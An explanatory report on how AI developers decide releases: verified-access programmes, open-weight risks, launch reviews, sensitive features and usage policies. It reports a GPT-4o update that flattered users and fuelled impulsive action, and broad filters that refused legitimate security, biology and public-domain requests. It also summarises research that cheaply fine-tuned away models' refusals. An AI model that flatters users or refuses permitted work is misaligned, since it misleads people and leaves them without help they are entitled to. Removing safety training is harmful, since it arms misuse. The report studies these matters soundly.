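By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic picked organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

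Anthropic also wrote on June 2 that it lacked safeguards robust enough for general access to a model like this, and that to its knowledge every other developer did too. Yet by June 12 it was offering such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It had addressed the problem by making the filters very broad. Fable blocked even security work with legitimate uses, and a similarly broad filter covered biology. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Releasing it earlier meant needless refusals for many ordinary users. By September, Anthropic had cut the biology filter's false alarms on elementary and medical questions by 85%, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. It had also begun letting the public use Fable to look for software flaws, though not to develop exploits.

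Access for defenders widened in a different way in August, when Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described putting the successor model inside security products. A customer of such a product might receive a list of suggested patches, but can't give the model instructions or ask it for an exploit. Individual researchers with a paid Claude account have been able to apply for direct access to Mythos models since October, about six months after the programme began with 50 hand-picked organisations.

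### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google moved much faster with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on October 28. It described the model as suited to finding vulnerabilities, checking whether attackers could exploit them and writing fixes. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) records that a group of cyber defenders got access that week, and that Google planned to add trusted partners gradually through its Fairwind Program. Google promised wider access "as soon as possible" but gave no date. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release.

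Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10, after a 13-day wait (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) described the earlier stage as a limited release to cybersecurity companies. Thirteen days is long enough for defenders to try out a model and report problems, but very little time to repair the flaws it finds, since Anthropic had already reported in June that checking, disclosing and patching flaws took longer than discovering them.

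### How verified access works

A small partner programme depends on the developer knowing each partner. Verified access relies partly on documents and checks instead, so far more people can apply. In 2025, Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from its output classifiers. It now has an online portal and publishes its requirements in *Cyber Verification Program*.

Applicants first choose one of three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds developing exploits and carrying out authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. An organisation submits a single application through one of its administrators.

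Applicants must then prove their identity. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their work, and those seeking Red Team Access must support the description with evidence. For example, a security firm can cite a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A small firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, publish information about its services, and supply a recent client reference or a redacted report.

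Anthropic also asks how well applicants protect their accounts, because someone who steals a verified account could get round the checks. Defense applicants must state that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys every seven days. From December 15, they will have to stop using long-lived keys. Red Team applicants must also have background checks and company-controlled devices, among other measures. Anthropic relies on the organisation's own statements for many of these controls.

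Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It reviews each Specialized application with the US government and sets no target time for a decision. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave some grounds for refusal. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

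Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards. The usage policy and biology filters still apply, and every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. An organisation in the Red Team tier can give access to at most 75 people, and one in the Specialized tier to at most 25. Approved users may still get refusals for permitted work. They need separate approval from Anthropic to use the model in services for clients.

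Anthropic continues to monitor people after approving them. Mythos models come with 30 days of data retention by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, although some customers are exempt. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove those who offer an unapproved service to clients.

The Life Sciences Verification Program applies the same approach to biology. In August, Anthropic still blocked professional biology and drug development work on Fable and limited researchers in those fields to its less capable Opus models. It had just enrolled the first participants in a new access programme developed with the US government. Members use Mythos with safeguards that allow professional research, while its other safeguards stay in place. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

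OpenAI has a similar system for biology, alongside Daybreak Blue for security work. Applicants need a verifiable identity, a link to an institution, and a research purpose that fits that institution's mission. Through its Life Science Research Special Access Program, OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have a contract with it, after reviewing their biosafety and security controls. These conditions make it easier for OpenAI to hold someone responsible, but they exclude capable biologists who work alone.

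These checks establish who somebody is and what they have done before but not what they will do next, so a dishonest employee of a reputable firm could pass all of them. The checks do make misuse easier to trace, and they give that employee something to lose.

### Open weights

A developer that has posted a model's weights cannot take them back, because anyone who has downloaded the file can keep it and share it. In 2023, Meta meant to give the weights of LLaMA only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly within about a week. Copies kept circulating even after Meta sent takedown requests.

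A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses its safeguards. Filters that run on its servers don't come with the download, and users can train away the model's refusals. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 model with a single graphics processor and less than $200. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore needs to know what the model could do after someone alters it to cause harm.

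Before OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it tested how dangerous someone could make them with further training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first trained the larger model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. They then made one version as capable as they could in biology by training it on tasks related to creating biological threats and letting it browse the web. They trained another version for hacking, using exercises in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

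Neither version reached OpenAI's High threshold. Both generally did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered without publishing its weights and had rated below High in both areas. The biology version did slightly better than other companies' open-weight models in some tests, but did not go far beyond what they could already do. OpenAI used these results in deciding to go ahead.

This was a demanding test, since few attackers would have OpenAI's computing power or experience in training models. But it measured only what people could do with the methods of 2025. Better training techniques or tools could make the same weights more dangerous later, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw them. The comparison with other open models can also miss a large total increase in danger if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last one. OpenAI could hardly justify publishing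 Astra's weights on the same evidence, because Astra's hacking ability already exceeds High without any malicious training.

OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the models. A stricter licence would have had some practical force, because it can require attribution, prohibit commercial use, or give the developer a claim against a company that builds a product in breach of the terms. Meta, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission to use Llama. Such terms work best on large companies, which have lawyers and care about their reputations.

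### The case for openness and the case for holding back

Open weights allow some research that no API does. Researchers can trace how a model produces an answer, retrain it, and repeat an old experiment on exactly the same system years later. With a closed model, they need the developer's permission. For example, outside organisations such as METR and Epoch AI could test Mythos Preview before its launch because Anthropic gave them access.

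Openness also helps competition and privacy. A small company can run an open model on its own hardware or move it to a cheaper host, while an API customer has to accept the developer's prices and rules. A hospital that runs the model itself does not have to send patient records to anyone. Anthropic is trying to offer some of this privacy to Mythos and Fable customers by letting large organisations keep the monitored data on cloud systems they control, but these customers still depend on Anthropic for the model.

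Businesses that depend on a developer for access to a model can lose that access through a government order. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, both inside and outside the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government approved some access to Mythos two weeks later, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such an order could not have switched off a model that customers had already downloaded, which gives companies and governments outside the United States a strong reason to want open weights.

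The same episode supports holding back, because it showed that a hosted model can be turned off quickly if someone discovers a serious danger. Restricted release can also give defenders a head start. The programmer Simon Willison found this persuasive for Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he noted that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that other models would soon be able to do the same.

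The value of a head start to defenders depends on how long it lasts and how they use it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI released Astra in September, though with its own restrictions. If someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, attackers will be able to use it freely, including to exploit flaws that defenders have found but not yet patched.

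## Decisions about sensitive features and product behaviour

Most release decisions concern matters other than biological weapons or hacking, such as whether a chatbot can write erotica, whether users can copy a real person's voice or face, whether children can use a product, or how agreeable a chatbot should be. The largest labs' safety frameworks set no thresholds for these questions, so staff rely more on judgement.

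### What goes into a launch decision

After a 2025 update to ChatGPT went wrong, OpenAI described its routine launch review in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first ran automated tests of the model's personality and of abilities such as maths and coding. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI called "vibe checks", to notice problems that the tests might miss. Safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could cause, but also included the model's answers about suicide and health. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people use and rate them.

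Only some of these checks could stop a launch by themselves. A model had to pass the main safety tests, but OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress. If an expert tester disliked a model's personality, someone still had to decide whether that mattered more than good test results, and OpenAI did not say who.

The company's list doesn't mention legal advice or a separate child-safety review. Both matter for features such as a video app that can show other companies' cartoon characters, or erotica meant only for adults. Commercial pressure can delay a feature as well as rush it. In December 2025, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to concentrate on ChatGPT's core experience, and plans for adult content were delayed.

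### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI updated the model's personality and helpfulness every few months. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

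People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked useful, weakened the main signal that had kept the model from becoming sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The automated tests had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had specifically asked the testers to look for it, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not become part of the launch process.

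OpenAI trusted the user trial over the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check on this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and training had already pushed the model towards answers they liked.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

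On May 2, OpenAI said that it would treat personality, deception, reliability and made-up facts as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was hard to measure and the A/B tests looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared this one to a good report on a service outage. The new rules gave testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI itself still decided when those doubts were serious enough to block a launch.

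### Four features compared

OpenAI and Character.AI made very different first decisions on four other sensitive features, and changed most of them later.

| Feature | First decision | Later decision | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning in OpenAI's Voice Engine | March 2024: a preview for a small group of testers | OpenAI left open whether it would release the feature widely | No release date given with the preview |
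| Copyrighted characters in OpenAI's Sora 2 | September 2025: owners had to opt out | October 2025: a move towards opt-in | OpenAI announced the end of Sora in March 2026 |
| Erotica in ChatGPT | October 2025: promised to adults for December | Two delays, then shelved in March 2026 | Still no launch date in September 2026 |
| Open-ended chat for under-18s on Character.AI | Allowed, with limits on sexual content from October 2024 | Ended by November 25, 2025 | The company is bankrupt, and a court will consider its sale on December 7 and 8, 2026 |

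### Voice cloning

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022. The model can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company saw early on that people could misuse it, so it released the model without the cloning feature. From September 2023, Voice Engine powered spoken conversations in ChatGPT, using only voices that OpenAI had created with professional actors. The company had begun showing the technology to policymakers that summer.

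When OpenAI previewed voice cloning in March 2024, it said the risks were especially worrying in an election year. Authorities in New Hampshire were already investigating robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice just before the state's primary. According to Fortune (2024), testers had to agree not to impersonate anyone without consent and to disclose that the voices were AI-generated. In a statement quoted by FlowingData (2024), OpenAI said it would use the tests to decide "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale".

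ElevenLabs sold voice cloning to the public and relied on consent rules and verification. Users making a quick copy had to declare that they had the right to use the voice. For its more accurate professional clones, the speaker had to read a short text aloud so that the company could compare the voices. A false declaration is easy to make, but the reading test stops someone from cloning a politician's voice from a recorded speech.

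OpenAI's caution kept its own product from being used in voice scams, but several startups were already selling voice cloning.

### Likeness and copyright in Sora 2

OpenAI was much less cautious with Sora 2, a video model it launched in a social app at the end of September 2025. The app would not generate recognisable public figures without their consent, and users could control who made videos with their "cameo", a digital version of themselves. But the app could generate copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* pointed out that OpenAI had itself objected to opt-out schemes for AI training data because they were hard to implement.

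Users quickly filled OpenAI's Sora app with characters from *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Talent agencies and studios advised clients to opt out, according to Cartoon Brew. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley warned in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits".

Within days of the launch, Altman's *Sora update #1* promised rights holders controls similar to the opt-in rule for people, including a way to keep their characters out of Sora altogether. OpenAI also planned to share revenue with owners who let users generate their characters. Altman wrote that the company had discussed the issue at length before launch, but it still chose a rule that left rights holders to protect themselves, and changed it when they objected. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) called the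 reversal predictable and suggested that OpenAI may have been courting controversy for publicity.

OpenAI also changed the opt-in rule for people after some users who had made their cameos available to everyone disliked what strangers made them say. It let them add written limits, such as a ban on political commentary, according to *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*.

Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that the new restrictions were blocking many kinds of harmless requests, including some for characters in the public domain.

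In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company. The deal collapsed when OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it was closing Sora. No money had changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sora had raised alarm in Hollywood, but OpenAI gave a commercial reason for closing it. In an internal memo described in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI said it needed the computing power more urgently for its core priorities. Downloads of the app had also fallen 45% by January.

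### Adult content in ChatGPT

Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI's ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When people criticised the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The company missed its December launch date and postponed the feature again in March 2026, saying it had more important upgrades to work on.

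Later that month, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisers. One adviser warned that the company could create a "sexy suicide coach", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026). These groups helped stop a feature that the chief executive had already promised, although OpenAI had not publicly given any of them a formal veto.

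Keeping erotica away from children was also a problem. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a system worldwide that estimates whether an account's user is an adult or a minor. On a service this large, even a fairly accurate system could make many mistakes. If ChatGPT had 30 million users under 18 and the system mistook one in ten for an adult, three million minors could get access to erotica.

Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. It had still not set a launch date by September 6, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). This time, people inside and around the company had warned of the likely harms before any user could experience them. But OpenAI shelved the feature the same week it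 closed Sora to save computing power, so it is hard to say how much the warnings influenced the decision.

### Under-18s on Character.AI

Children had come to harm before Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the chatbots. His family sued that October. The company introduced the changes the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

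More families sued over the following year. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25, limit them to two hours a day until then, and introduce new age checks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). About 10% of its 20 million users were under 18. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

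That was a much bigger concession than the one in 2024. Blocking sexual messages makes sense if the danger lies in particular content that a better filter could catch. By 2025, the company acknowledged that long, open-ended conversations with an artificial character might be harmful whatever the character said. It settled several of the lawsuits in 2026, so those cases never went to trial, where the court could have examined what the company had known beforehand.

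Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would verify users' ages. Teenagers kept access to other features. A year later, state attorneys general counted 2.1 million accounts registered to minors among the company's 21 million US accounts. Many of these accounts may be old or used only for features that the company still allows, so the count doesn't show that the ban failed.

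Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It then put its platform and users' chats up for auction. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing in part that nobody could transfer the platform without the safeguards that state laws require. On December 2, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November, as the winning bidder for the platform. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s and has promised to keep the same safety standards. If the court approves the sale, the new owner will decide whether to go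 beyond what the law requires for any teenagers who join later.

OpenAI chose to keep teenagers as users but give them a stricter product. On August 18, 2026, it began rolling out a separate teen version of ChatGPT and trying to enrol young users automatically, according to *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026). The child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the teen version and in October called it an unacceptable risk, saying it had failed in five key areas.

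### Launching early or waiting

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI argued that tests cannot predict every problem and that real use reveals subtle ones. Two days of public use had revealed a fault that the company's entire review missed. Altman made a similar argument about Sora, saying he expected "some good decisions and some missteps" and that OpenAI would fix the missteps quickly. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones* noted a precedent in YouTube, where piracy was common until a lawsuit pushed the company to check every upload against copyrighted material.

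This approach works best when the harm appears quickly and the people affected have enough power to make the company respond. Film studios got Sora's rule changed within days, but Character.AI didn't end open-ended chat for minors until a year after Setzer's family sued. No later change could undo his death, and a new filter does little for people whose photos strangers have already turned into sexual images, as happened with xAI's Grok image editor. When OpenAI closed Sora, civil society groups complained that people harmed by its videos still had no redress (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*).

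Waiting also has drawbacks. People go without useful applications, such as voice cloning for translation, and adults who want erotica from a chatbot can get it from a less careful company. A delay is easier to justify if the developer uses it to learn something, as OpenAI said it would about emotional attachment. Sometimes the developer can release the useful part of a feature first. In 2023, OpenAI used Voice Engine to give ChatGPT a voice but did not let the public use it to copy other people's voices.

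## What usage policies forbid and require

Almost every developer bans fraud, harassment and illegal content in its usage policy. Developers disagree more about politics, sex, automated decisions about people, and the use of a model's answers to train another model.

### The policies of 2024

Klyman surveyed the usage policies of 30 developers as of April 2024, reading each policy line by line and listing every distinct use that any developer prohibited. Klyman then reread all the policies and counted a restriction as present only if its wording was nearly identical to the list's. The paper reports 127 distinct restrictions, while Klyman's public dataset has 128.

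All 30 developers banned illegal uses. Twenty-six explicitly banned misinformation and the same number banned harassment, while 21 mentioned child sexual abuse or other harm to children. Klyman took this difference as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm. But a ban on illegal uses already covers child sexual abuse material, while a developer that wants to ban misinformation has to mention it because much of it is legal.

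Developers differed most over content that is sensitive but usually legal. Nine developers, all startups, banned political content such as campaigning or lobbying, while Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule. Eight restricted medical advice, seven mentioned weapons, and only four mentioned content that promotes eating disorders. Baidu and DeepSeek banned "subverting state power" and harming the state's honour, in line with Chinese regulations.

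Anthropic listed the most restrictions (69), followed by OpenAI and Cohere (46 each). The Technology Innovation Institute listed six. These totals are a rough guide to strictness, because one broad ban can cover several narrow ones. Developers of open-weight models had slightly more restrictions on average than other developers (24.5 against 20). Klyman suggested that many of the open-weight developers had copied a long standard list from the Responsible AI Licenses, and that a developer gives up little by adding a ban it can't enforce.

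Klyman also gave seven examples of models without a usage policy: Mixtral, Grok-1, MusicGen, Microsoft's Phi-2, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX 20B, Databricks' MPT-30B and Alibaba's Qwen-VL. Some were research models whose makers advised against using them in products. Alibaba allowed commercial use of Qwen-VL, but its licence restricted companies with more than 100 million users and banned training other models on Qwen-VL's outputs.

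A later comparison, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), sorted five developers' terms, as in force in November 2025, into 15 broad categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15 categories, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. A gap in the table doesn't always mean that a company allows something. The table shows no Google rule on privacy or on attacks against computer systems, but Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last changed in December 2024, bans both privacy violations and malware.

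### Anthropic's universal prohibitions

The current version of Anthropic's usage policy, which took effect on November 12, 2026, contains 15 groups of prohibitions that apply to all users. Most concern harm to other people through means such as weapons, hacking, fraud, harassment or invasion of privacy. One group protects the company's own service and includes bans on paying with stolen cards and on opening a new account after losing an old one.

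Many of the rules depend on whether the user is honest or has permission. A campaign can ask Claude to draft a speech for its candidate, but it can't use Claude to invent an endorsement or to make robocalls while hiding that they are AI-generated. Users can write satire in a politician's voice if they clearly present it as satire. A company can publish articles praising its product, but it can't set up a network of apparently independent websites so that search engines and AI models repeat the praise.

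Other prohibitions have no such condition. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content, including erotic chats between adults. It also bans sexualising minors, including in fiction and role-play, and counts anyone under 18 as a minor, whatever the local law. Its weapons rules cover conventional, biological and nuclear arms, and software that helps a weapon find its target. A more unusual rule forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models".

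Anthropic forbids using Claude to make or suggest a decision to investigate, arrest, charge, sentence or parole someone, even if a police officer reviews the suggestion. It also forbids using Claude for facial recognition and predictive policing, but allows police and courts to use it for legal research.

### Anthropic's conditions for high-risk uses

Anthropic allows other consequential uses if a person stays responsible for the result. It calls these uses High-risk AI Recommendations and lists 11 areas.

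| Area | Recommendations covered |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on someone's rights or case; documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosis, treatment, doses, and interpretation of someone's symptoms or test results |
| Finance | Personal advice on specific investments or taxes; tax returns |
| Credit | Loans, interest rates, credit limits and credit scores |
| Insurance | Prices, coverage, claims and cancellations |
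| Housing | Approving, denying or ranking applications; evictions and foreclosures |
| Employment | Hiring, pay, shifts, promotion, evaluation and discipline |
| Education and credentials | Admissions, important exams, professional licences and findings of misconduct |
| Healthcare access | Triage, waiting lists and eligibility for care |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility, amounts, suspension and termination |
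| Legal status and adjudication | Civil and administrative cases, arbitration, immigration, asylum and citizenship |

Two conditions apply in each area. First, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it or gives it to someone who might rely on it. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, the authority to change the recommendation, and a licence if the law requires one for that work. Second, the business must clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision affects, that AI helped produce it. It doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic.

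These conditions do not cover general information. Claude can explain how a blood-pressure drug works without a doctor's involvement, but a clinic's app must involve a doctor before it tells a patient to change the dose. Claude can also help the patient understand advice a doctor has already given. The conditions also exclude internal research and summaries, decisions a person has already made, and fixed formulas that don't allow the model to make judgements about an individual.

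Anthropic also waives the review for some decisions that are entirely in a person's favour, if the law permits. An insurer can let Claude approve a claim in full without a reviewer, but a partial payment needs one. The waiver also covers approval of care that a clinician has ordered, access to a healthcare programme, and public benefits. It does not extend to loans, jobs or housing, where accepting one applicant often means rejecting another.

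A separate set of rules covers machines that act on Claude's outputs without a person approving each action. Anthropic lists six kinds of High-risk Physical Action:

- moving through spaces where people may be present, as a delivery robot does
- applying enough force to injure someone
- controlling dangerous energy or materials, such as high voltage or toxic chemicals
- acting on the human body, for example by giving a drug or performing surgery
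- controlling safety systems, such as fire alarms or emergency shutoffs
- running industrial processes in which a fault could hurt workers or the public

A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and the machine must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits such as those on speed, force and temperature. For example, if someone tricks Claude into telling a warehouse robot to drive too fast, the robot's own controller should block the command. Household devices are exempt if the worst they could cause is discomfort or inconvenience. So are systems that only monitor equipment, and plans that a qualified person checks before a machine carries them out.

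### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI groups its rules under protecting people, respecting privacy, keeping young people safe, empowering people, and training models. Its policy is much shorter than Anthropic's and leaves more terms undefined. It bans real-money gambling and political campaigning, which Anthropic does not. It also prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and sexual role-play involving minors. It has no general ban on sexual content for adults, but this does not oblige OpenAI to provide erotica itself.

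OpenAI also treats police work differently, letting police forces and intelligence agencies apply for approval, subject to conditions on human judgement and surveillance. But the general rules "never" allow some uses, including predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on profiling or personal traits.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to Anthropic's high-risk conditions is its ban on automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI gives 12 areas as examples, including housing, employment, credit, medicine and migration. The rule covers transactions and submissions as well as decisions. An AI agent that files a visa application would therefore need a person to review the filing, even if the applicant had asked the agent to file it.

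OpenAI does not define an adequate review or say what qualifications the reviewer needs, and this rule does not require anyone to tell the affected person about the AI. OpenAI is stricter about tools that offer tailored advice in fields where advisers need a licence, such as law or medicine. A licensed professional must be appropriately involved, and the tool must not imply that the AI has professional credentials.

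### Google and the specialised companies

Google's policy sorts prohibited uses into four short groups: dangerous or illegal activities, security, sexual or violent content, and deception. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google applies a general exception to the entire list, under which it may allow a prohibited use for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or if the public benefits substantially outweigh the harms. A novelist or historian therefore has a better argument than under a flat ban, but Google decides whether to accept it.

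Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) contain ten brief community guidelines. The company tries to keep its image service suitable for families, so it bans adult content and gore. It also bans images for political campaigns. The terms set no conditions for high-risk decisions, which matter less for an image service.

| Company | Sexual content | Politics | Decisions about people |
|---|---|---|---|
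| Anthropic | Bans explicit content and erotic chats | Bans deception and voter suppression, but not open campaigning | Requires qualified review and disclosure |
| OpenAI | Bans sexual violence, non-consensual content and sexual content involving minors | Bans campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Requires human review |
| Google | Bans pornography, with possible exceptions | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | Requires human supervision if a decision could seriously harm someone's rights |
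| Midjourney | Bans adult content | Bans campaign images and attempts to influence elections | No specific rule |

ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated on October 9, covers both how people generate voice audio and how they use it afterward. It also applies to people who use the company's voices through a reseller or another company's app. In 2024, according to a summary by Plushcap, ElevenLabs banned political campaigning and the impersonation of candidates, and blocked users from generating some politicians' voices.

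According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the companion chatbot company Character.AI bans encouraging or glorifying suicide, self-harm and eating disorders but lets users discuss them, so someone can still ask for support. Under its terms, also recorded by ConductAtlas, users "bear all risks" of using what its chatbots generate, which is a lot to ask of someone who turns to a chatbot in distress. Inworld, which provides technology for AI characters, exempts purely fictional contexts from some of its content rules, so a villain in a video game can make violent threats.

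### Two kinds of open-weight licence

Most popular open-weight models come with no usage policy that a user would easily find. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) referred to a usage policy, although 85% named a licence. This doesn't show that policies have become rarer since Klyman's survey, which covered developers rather than models and included only developers that had policies.

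Meta restricts the use of its Llama models through a licence. Anyone who accepted the Llama 2 licence agreed not to use the model, or let others use it, to operate critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery. Klyman noted that this could stop a robotics company from using Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands. Anthropic would allow the same work under its conditions for physical actions. Meta also required users to cover the cost of third-party claims arising from their use of the model. Google applies its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) to altered versions of its health models as well as the originals.

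The Apache 2.0 licence has no list of prohibited uses. It was the most common licence in the 2026 study, covering 223 of the 500 models. Developers sometimes publish a usage policy alongside it, but Chae and colleagues argue that the licence leaves little legal room for one. The licence already gives people a broad right to use and change the model, does not require them to accept any further agreement, and sets out all the conditions for redistribution.

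Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and most use the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba has a separate usage policy for Qwen, but does not mention it in the models' cards or licences, so someone could read everything that came with a Qwen model and still not know about the restrictions. A custom licence such as Meta's at least puts its restrictions in the agreement, though lawyers still disagree about whether copyright protects model weights.

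### A landlord's tool for ranking applicants

Suppose a landlord uses an AI tool to rank 60 applicants for a flat. This is a high-risk use under Anthropic's rules because the housing category includes ranking. Someone with experience in assessing tenants must review the ranking before the landlord acts on it, and the landlord must tell the applicants that AI helped produce the decision. A software firm that builds the tool on Claude can add a review screen and a notice, but it can't make the landlord read the applications carefully.

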